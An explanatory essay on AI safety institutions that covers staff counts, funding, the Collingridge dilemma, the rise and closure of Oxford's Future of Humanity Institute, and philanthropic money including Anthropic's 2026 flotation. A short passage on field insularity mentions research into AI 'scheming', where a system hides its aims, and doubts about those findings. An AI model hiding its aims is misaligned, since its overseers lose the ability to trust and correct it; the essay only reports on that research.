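# Institutions for AI safety: funding, status, talent and acting before harm

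## What the institutions of AI safety are for, and the questions to ask of each

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers look at accidents, deliberate misuse (such as using a model to help break into a computer network) and systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

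Part of the work in AI safety is technical. Some researchers work on interpretability, which means studying the inside of a model to learn how it arrives at an answer. Others train models to follow their designers' intentions, or attack a model's safeguards to see how easily they fail. The non-technical work covers policy, law, forecasting and advocacy. The neighbouring field of AI ethics overlaps with AI safety but deals more with discrimination and fairness.

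AI safety institutions do five main jobs, and many do more than one. Some produce research, as the Future of Humanity Institute did at Oxford until it closed in 2024. Some train people, as the MATS programme has done since 2021 by placing newcomers with experienced researchers. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and report what they find. METR, a non-profit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute are both evaluators. Other institutions advise governments, and a very few enforce rules, as the European Union's AI Office does.

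### How many people do this work

The best recent estimate is that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. It comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a discussion forum post. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. Most of the technical organisations on the post's list have ten people or fewer.

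The author looked for organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. Readers found errors in both directions. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. The author agreed that the figure covers people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out university researchers who work on safety under another label.

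The AI companies' staff numbers are the largest source of doubt. The forum post gives a total of 85 technical safety staff for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, reports a higher count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and included temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the numbers were too low, but declined to supply their own.

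Replacing the forum post's entries for these companies with Glass.ai's figure raises the total to nearly 1,400, and the field has probably grown since September 2025. A range of 1,100 to 2,000 therefore seems safer than any single number. Even 2,000 is less than a fifth of the four companies' workforce.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at academic conferences, found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Staff at dedicated AI safety organisations grew much more slowly, so many of the new authors probably work elsewhere.

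### Why markets and universities supply too little

A company that sells AI models bears only part of the harm they cause, so it has less reason than society to pay for safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs a developer £1 million and would prevent £10 million of harm on average, of which £500,000 would fall on the developer through lost customers and legal claims. Running the test would leave society £9 million better off but the developer £500,000 worse off. The developer will pay more to stop its product annoying customers than to protect strangers. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose sales to one that does not.

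Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, says that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives alone did not prevent these incidents. Researchers who want more support for safety have an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, ignorance cannot explain why the incidents happened.

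Universities fill some of the gap, since they produce plenty of knowledge that nobody can sell. But academic careers depend on new findings, and testing means repeating much the same tests on each new model, sometimes under a confidentiality agreement. Academics also work with what they can access. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and the internals of models, and rarely use evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. Limited access could explain that pattern, but so could the training and preferences of computer scientists.

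The developers hold the models and most of the information about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists such "information asymmetries" among the main difficulties for policymakers, along with market failures, gaps in scientific understanding and problems of institutional design and coordination. The previous edition also described what companies know that governments do not, and how competitive pressure makes risk management a lower priority. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to that edition, highlights both points as important. Glass.ai, for example, had to search LinkedIn as an outsider to count the companies' safety staff.

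The developers can also outbid their overseers for staff. Someone who can find a dangerous capability in a frontier model can usually help build frontier models too, and the companies pay more than a university, a charity or a ministry can. An overseer may spend two years training a good examiner and then lose her to a company she used to examine.

This kind of dependence can lead to capture, in which an oversight body drifts towards the interests of those it oversees or depends on. Capture can happen without bribery. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to word its findings gently, and so does an official who hopes for a job at the company. Moving the funding elsewhere does not remove the danger, because a body that relies on one donor's grants can drift towards that donor's interests.

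### The timing problem

An institution with money, staff and access still has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling give his formulation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young and society could still control it, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

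USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* uses the car as an example. In Henry Ford's time people could still have influenced how the car developed, but they could hardly have foreseen what exhaust fumes and traffic would do to cities. By the time those effects were obvious, millions of people lived and worked in places they could reach only by car.

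Better research at the outset would help only to a limited extent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. That same process makes the technology difficult to control.

The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. USC Dornsife also mentions life-threatening door latches, which engineers replaced with push doors after a media outcry, and antibiotics, whose overuse has bred resistant bacteria. Waiting for evidence is a tolerable policy for the first kind of harm, because manufacturers can change a latch, but a poor one for the second, because nobody can recall a resistant strain.

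AI shows both halves of the dilemma. The 2026 international report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describes the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". It adds that benchmark results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Its scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau near current capabilities to dramatic acceleration. Meanwhile, investment and data centres create commitments that are hard to undo. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, warns that governance may respond too slowly to shape the technology's path before it locks in, though his framework is conceptual and he does not test it on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of the problem an "evidence dilemma",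 because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to cope with this problem by preparing rules, evidence and staff for a technology's effects before those effects occur. It need not involve prediction; Genus and Stirling describe the anticipation that advocates of responsible innovation have in mind as exploring possibilities. Collingridge emphasized keeping decisions corrigible, that is, easy to correct once they turn out to be mistaken. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error. Genus and Stirling also point out that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may come from similar decisions, even when nobody yet has it for the technology in question. Experience with nuclear power or pollution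 control may therefore be of some use to people who oversee AI.

### The case against early rules

Critics of early regulation can argue from Collingridge's own premise that if nobody can know a technology's harms at the outset, a rule written then rests on a guess. Its drafters must define which systems it covers and what counts as dangerous, and they will base both definitions on the systems that exist at the time.

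The rule then becomes entrenched, much as a technology does. Companies build compliance departments around it, and auditors sell certificates for it. Large firms can afford the paperwork, but smaller rivals cannot. The legislators who spent years on the compromise are reluctant to reopen it. Society now has a rule, as well as a technology, that is hard to change. The rule may address the wrong problem while officials and the public believe that somebody has dealt with the matter.

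Recent history gives the argument some support. According to Computer Weekly's account of the 2026 report, capabilities improved over the previous year through "inference-time scaling", which lets a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A rule from a few years earlier that sorted models only by the computing power used to train them would have missed part of that improvement.

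This is a strong argument against detailed technical requirements that are hard to amend. It is a much weaker argument against hiring testers, securing access to models or requiring developers to report incidents, because these measures produce the knowledge that critics say is missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers for this kind of reporting.

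The remaining disagreement is about the risk of waiting. As noted in the column in Mint, nuclear energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals built their safety regimes over decades, often after catastrophic failures. That approach works if society can absorb the first failures and the technology changes slowly enough for people to learn from them. People who expect AI's early failures to be limited and instructive have good reason to prefer it, but people who think one of those failures could be irreversible do not. Frontier models are also improving so quickly that it is doubtful there would be time to learn from early failures.

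### Five questions

An Oxford research institute and a European regulator have little in common on paper. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who pays, and on what terms? The size of a budget matters less than it seems. A one-year grant and an endowment can buy the same number of researchers and very different degrees of independence. It also matters who can stop the money, and whether that person or company has a stake in the findings.

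2. Why do able people join, and why do they stay? An institution that cannot match company salaries has to offer something else: academic standing, perhaps, or a chance to work on models that outsiders never see. Attracting a talented 25-year-old is one task. Keeping her after she has become good enough to supervise others is another, and usually harder.

3. What can the body see before release? Testing of a model by an evaluator before its developer releases it is known as pre-deployment testing, and it varies enormously. One evaluator may get a few days with the finished product, another a version with the safeguards switched off and the company's internal records. An evaluator's position also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the access after an unwelcome result.

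4. What can it make others do? Some bodies can only publish. Others can hold a company to a contract, and a regulator with legal powers may be able to demand documents or impose fines. Power and sight do not always go together: an evaluator may know a great deal about a model and have no means of delaying it, while a regulator with the power to delay it may know very little.

5. Did it act before or after the risk appeared? Answering this means comparing dates: when the body had its staff, access and powers in place, and when the dangerous capability or the first harm showed itself. Success is hard to prove here, because a harm that never happened leaves no record. The best available evidence is a particular decision that the institution changed, such as a release that a developer postponed or a safeguard that it added after a test.

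## A university institute: the Future of Humanity Institute and academic standing

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, including advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with enough money for three years, but it lasted nearly 19, until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It had about 40 staff at its peak, and it trained or employed many people who now work on AI safety and policy.

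Most of the public record on FHI comes from people who worked there. Sandberg, one of its earliest researchers, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough's article in the magazine Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, relies largely on interviews with former staff. Asterisk receives money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was FHI's largest donor.

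### Founding and money

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom had met Martin and made his case to the university's development office, and a small part of the gift paid for FHI. Bostrom would have struggled to find the money elsewhere. As Sandberg points out, academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these.

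The final report gives these as the main sources of money:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School (James Martin's gift) | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
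| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Much of FHI's early funding was tied to specific subjects. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years, and they took on less relevant projects for the money. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, a fair number of which they may have written mainly to satisfy grants. Under later funding from Amlin, they had to study the models that insurers use to predict catastrophes.

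Open Philanthropy's grants were unrestricted, but a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI's hiring. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. His figures suggest that the institute must also be free to spend the money. FHI could pay for more researchers but needed the faculty's permission to employ them.

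### What came out of it

FHI's researchers liked to find a neglected topic, show that progress on it was possible, and then leave it to others. They began with the ethics of human enhancement and turned to AI around 2011. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke at their first AI conference in January of that year. They hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that had started as one chapter of a book about several kinds of catastrophe.

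Several organisations grew out of this work. An FHI administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. A blog that FHI helped to launch in 2006 led to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers still publish. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team. The team left the university in 2021 and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

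Former staff also joined AI companies. Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to Ough, every major language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic.

FHI began working on AI safety early, but it had no formal right to examine a company's models and no power to make anyone act on its conclusions. Its influence depended on books, briefings and the later careers of its staff, so it is hard to name a release that a developer delayed because of FHI.

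Some critics believe that the early warnings did harm. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement around these ideas before turning against it, told Hendrix in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the leading AI companies grew directly out of that movement. On this view, DeepMind's founders started the company because they had come to believe that superintelligent AI would decide humanity's future. Torres accepts that large technology companies invested for profit, so the race might have begun anyway. Still, publicising the danger of a technology years in advance also alerts ambitious people to the power it will bring.

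### What the Oxford name bought and what it cost

Being part of Oxford helped FHI get a hearing for a subject that sounded strange. The UK parliament invited at least eight of FHI's researchers to present their work, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015. In a 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord. FHI also easily attracted applicants and journalists.

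The effect of Oxford's name is difficult to separate from that of the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI has flourished since it left Oxford, but by then it had built up four years of research and contacts. The name probably helped most at the start, when ministers and applicants had little else to judge by.

FHI's recruits did not have to teach, and over time they came under less pressure to publish in journals. In return they accepted Oxford's pay scales and contracts of two or three years. FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. Since dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates. Short contracts also meant that FHI would shrink quickly if it lost the right to replace people who left.

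The faculty's control over appointments did FHI the most harm. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. This was a problem because the institute needed computer scientists and biologists. It also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic background.

The university was slow, too. FHI's staff had a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the first wave of Covid-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to expand it to warn the whole world of a second wave. A donor offered the money, but according to Ough, the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would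 have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

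In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Torres was about to publish a 1996 email in which Bostrom had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. The university suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Later that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

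FHI blamed the faculty. Its closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty intended the freezes to stifle their work.

The university has said much less. Its statement to Ough said, in part, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Bostrom reports that the university told him, more specifically, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him, and the faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined to comment.

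The rest of the faculty's case comes from other people's accounts. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. When FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, relations got worse.

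These accounts are compatible, and Sandberg concedes much of the second. He says FHI put too little effort into university politics and sometimes badly misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of the university. The freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot explain it, though it may have hastened FHI's closure. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute concerned with very large questions, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the faculty objected more to how FHI worked and what it produced than to its subject.

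### How academic rewards work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. The comparison with money is apt because universities partly make up for lower pay with status.

A doctorate shows that established scholars accept someone as a contributor to their discipline. In peer review, specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Citations in later papers measure how much other scholars noticed it. Appointment committees consider peer-reviewed papers and citations when they decide who gets tenure, a permanent post. Prizes go to the people whose discoveries scholars in the discipline value most. At each stage, the judges come from within the discipline and reward what is new to it.

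This system suits a good deal of AI safety research, but it penalises some of the most useful work. A study of whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon needs a computer scientist and a biologist, but their departments may not regard it as a real contribution to either subject. Slow publication also hinders urgent work. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in frontier AI research.

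Other findings are too dangerous to publish. *AI safety* (2020), a survey of the literature, notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result may be doing what society needs, but she can't show that result to a tenure committee.

Many safety researchers responded by doing without these rewards. They post their papers online before review, or write for LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where informed readers may reply within hours. Newcomers can take a fellowship instead of a doctorate. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not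 know how to write conference papers, and were too busy.

### A community that judges itself

The first of those reasons troubles outsiders most. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The study is qualitative and does not measure the quality of what the community produces.

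They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, is led by the movement's discussions to a job at an AI company, and reads safety papers on the same community's forums in her spare time. Members carry their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, highlights the study's points about close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

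This leads to the charge that a closed community certifies its own work. If the people who advise a newcomer, fund her project, judge her prize entry and comment on her paper all belong to one circle, an outsider learns very little from their approval. On the AI Alignment Forum, for example, authors join by earning the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

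Funding can bring more academics into a field without getting them to examine its ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. She said they treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed later in 2022, and the fund collapsed with it.

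There is some evidence that insularity has damaged the research itself. Transformer, which also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports complaints from specialists in language processing that newcomers from AI safety rediscover methods already in the literature. It also cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. Confirmation bias misled the scientists who worked with apes, and the group fears that people who already expect rogue AI will be too quick to find it. These concerns do not prove that the field's main results are wrong.

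Ahmed's own study is open to a similar objection. It appeared in a special issue of First Monday for papers about power in AI that had struggled to get published. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that reviewers elsewhere had found such papers too negative about the community.

Defenders of the forums reply that new fields usually begin outside established venues because they have no reviewers yet. Sandberg makes this argument from experience at FHI, where several topics attracted sneers at first and became respectable years later. He urges others to support subjects that have no settled methods. The reply is only partly right. As Transformer points out, academics in universities laid the foundations of modern AI, including the basic method for training neural networks. Early sneers also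 don't show that an idea is good, since bad ideas attract them too.

The argument was much stronger in 2008 than it is today. The field then had only a handful of researchers, and there was hardly anyone else to review their work. AI safety papers now appear regularly at machine-learning conferences, which have their own reviewers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers a reasonable compromise in which researchers could keep their forums but would have to publish their materials and document their checks, so that outsiders could challenge the results.

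### Academic standing in 2025 and 2026

AI safety is now well established in computer science departments. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the study of catastrophic AI risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher about to become a professor at Boston University, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. Senior scientists have made the subject more credible. Stuart Russell founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016, and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

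Academic acceptance of AI safety has come mostly from machine learning and language processing. *Whose Safety?* counted 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025, of which 97.1% appeared at venues in those fields and only 63 at three AI ethics venues. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72% of the papers. Almost none covered the catastrophic risks that AI safety advocates talk about in public.

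Academic incentives are one explanation. Machine learning reviewers know how to judge a better test score but may not know how to judge an argument about human extinction, so ambitious researchers write papers that report better scores. Some of the missing work also appears in preprints and on forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, acknowledges that such reviews leave out these sources, which hold a significant part of the field.

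Students who train in these departments have strong reasons to leave. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any computer science department has. The average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers also believe they must join a company to study the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics.

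The border between universities and companies is blurred. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps who writes safety papers with whom and finds that researchers with credentials from both sides connect the two. But a researcher who moves to a company usually gives up some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for anything unflattering, until researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared. Researchers who want to avoid both company lawyers and university committees often go to non-profits, most of which depend on a small group of donors.

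## Philanthropy: Coefficient Giving and the new money from AI companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest of those donors. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple still provide most of its money. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and effective altruism, according to the Associated Press. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good.

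A second source of money appeared in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. The company, its founders and its employees have promised to give away stock worth more than $250 billion on paper. Most of it cannot move before spring 2027, and nobody has said how much will go to AI safety.

### What the field has spent

The AI safety field spent only $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an article on the effective altruism movement's website. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and together they spent about $6.6 million. The article forecast $10.5 million for 2017, "a very loose guess" that others have since quoted as about $9 million.

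Later estimates count different things, so this table shows the growth only roughly.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of groups that explicitly aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same, with a guess at the cost of company researchers |
| 2017 | $9–10.5 million | A forecast on the same basis |
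| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruists' money, worked out from Open Philanthropy's grants |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of spending to reduce AI risk |
| 2023 | $120 million | Grants by three large funds, plus rough figures for companies, universities and individuals |
| 2025 | $550 million | Grants by eight philanthropic funders |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | Plans and projections for nine philanthropic funders, made before Anthropic's flotation |

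The last two totals are sums of what the main funders have published or announced. They count some money twice, because these funders also give to one another. Coefficient accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total, not counting any grants it did not publish. The 2026 total is even less certain, because it includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, on the assumption that Longview moves as much money in the second half of the year as in the first.

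Neither total covers the AI companies' own safety teams. At $600,000 each, a rough 2023 figure for pay and overheads at OpenAI and Anthropic, the 373 people Glass.ai counted would add about $220 million a year. Governments also fund research, sometimes with philanthropists' help. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money.

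Output has probably grown more slowly than spending. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gives the example of a researcher who leaves a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI. The recorded cost of her work rises about tenfold, though she may be doing much the same research as before.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses grants

Coefficient's staff find most of their grants through their own research. They also accept applications and publish requests for proposals on particular subjects. A grant investigator studies each proposal, and Coefficient funds it if the expected benefit per dollar is high enough. In 2025 it published 226 AI safety grants, averaging nearly $1.8 million. Earlier grants include $6.9 million for Epoch, which tracks AI progress, and $4 million for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

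Coefficient had very few people to make these judgements for a funder of its size. In late 2025 its technical safety team had three grant investigators, who had evaluated more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each. By the following summer, about 70 people worked on its AI safety grantmaking as a whole. In its review of 2024, Coefficient admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because it struggled to find qualified senior staff.

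Coefficient influences the field by deciding which organisations get enough money to operate. It cannot inspect an unreleased model or order a company to do anything. It was funding AI safety research years before ChatGPT made the subject widely known.

### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient provided about 70% of the total in 2025 and, on current plans, will provide a little over half in 2026. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, noted that many safety organisations got roughly 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures, and called this "an extreme degree of centralisation".

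Good Ventures' funding decisions have affected what the field works on. By the time Todd wrote, it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups from the community around LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been half of the field ten years earlier, was one of the groups that lost funding. Many think tanks outside the United States also went without Good Ventures' money because they did not want to seem influenced by an American funder. Each of these decisions may have been right, but a mistake by one foundation can close off a line of research everywhere, in a field where nobody yet knows which lines will succeed.

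Relying on one grant makes hiring harder. A director who gets 80% of her budget from one grant can't responsibly promise anyone a job after the grant ends. She also has to wonder whether hiring a researcher with unusual views will make renewal less likely.

The effect on criticism is the hardest to measure, because there is no record of people who keep quiet to protect a grant. Some recipients of Coefficient's money do still speak up. Transformer, for example, has criticised the field's insularity. But a magazine that writes about many organisations risks less than a small research group that wants to criticise its main funder.

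Coefficient has asked for more independent donors. It estimates that the projects it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them. Coefficient has an interest in a high estimate because it is trying to attract other people's money, but it is also openly admitting that Good Ventures leaves cost-effective projects unfunded. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot but he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role", as KSL reported.

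### How the other funders work

The smaller funders differ more in method than in subject.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | Organises grant rounds, mainly with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Swiss non-profit that makes grants and also invests for profit |
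| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Supports mostly academic researchers |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | Pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps |
| Manifund | $6 million | Gives budgets to regrantors and publishes everything |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | Makes small grants to individuals and new projects |

Manifund is the clearest example of regranting, in which a funder gives other people or organizations a budget and lets them choose the grants. Its regrantors decide independently and can pay out within days. With the equivalent of one full-time employee, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient. The average grant was about $26,000, which might support someone for a few months while they test an idea.

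A large funder cannot investigate grants that small without spending a good part of the money on the investigation. Regranting also lets people with different opinions back different projects. But a regrantor with little time will tend to fund people she already knows, so regranting can reproduce the closed circles that outsiders complain about. Publishing each grant at least lets other people see the pattern.

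The Survival and Flourishing Fund is slower. Its 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and recommendations are due between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, uses the same process but plans four rounds a year. Tallinn is more willing than most donors to support efforts to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches.

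An organisation can have several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has received grants from both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Such a group can survive if one funder stops giving, but it has to meet the expectations of both. It also needs to check where its funders get their money. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy, so a group with grants from both depended on Open Philanthropy more than it appeared to.

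### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, but had dropped to $87.64 by 23 November.

Anthropic has given 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, to its new Public Benefit Fund. It disclosed this in its S-1, the document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. At $87.64 a share, the stake was worth about $74 billion. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. The news site TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price. If so, the next addition would become possible at $124.50 a share.

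The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. A US private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that a limited liability company has no such duty and can disclose less. But Anthropic gives up some tax relief, since it can claim a deduction only once shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement reflected "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now".

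Anthropic's employees are a separate source of donations, and about half of them take part in the company's donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares. It added the Public Benefit Fund, then worth about $80 billion, to reach its widely reported total of $156 billion.

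That total assumed a price of about $95 a share. Canelakes recalculated it at $87.64 and got $144 billion. The $12 billion drop came from two trading days of share price changes, and nobody had changed a promise.

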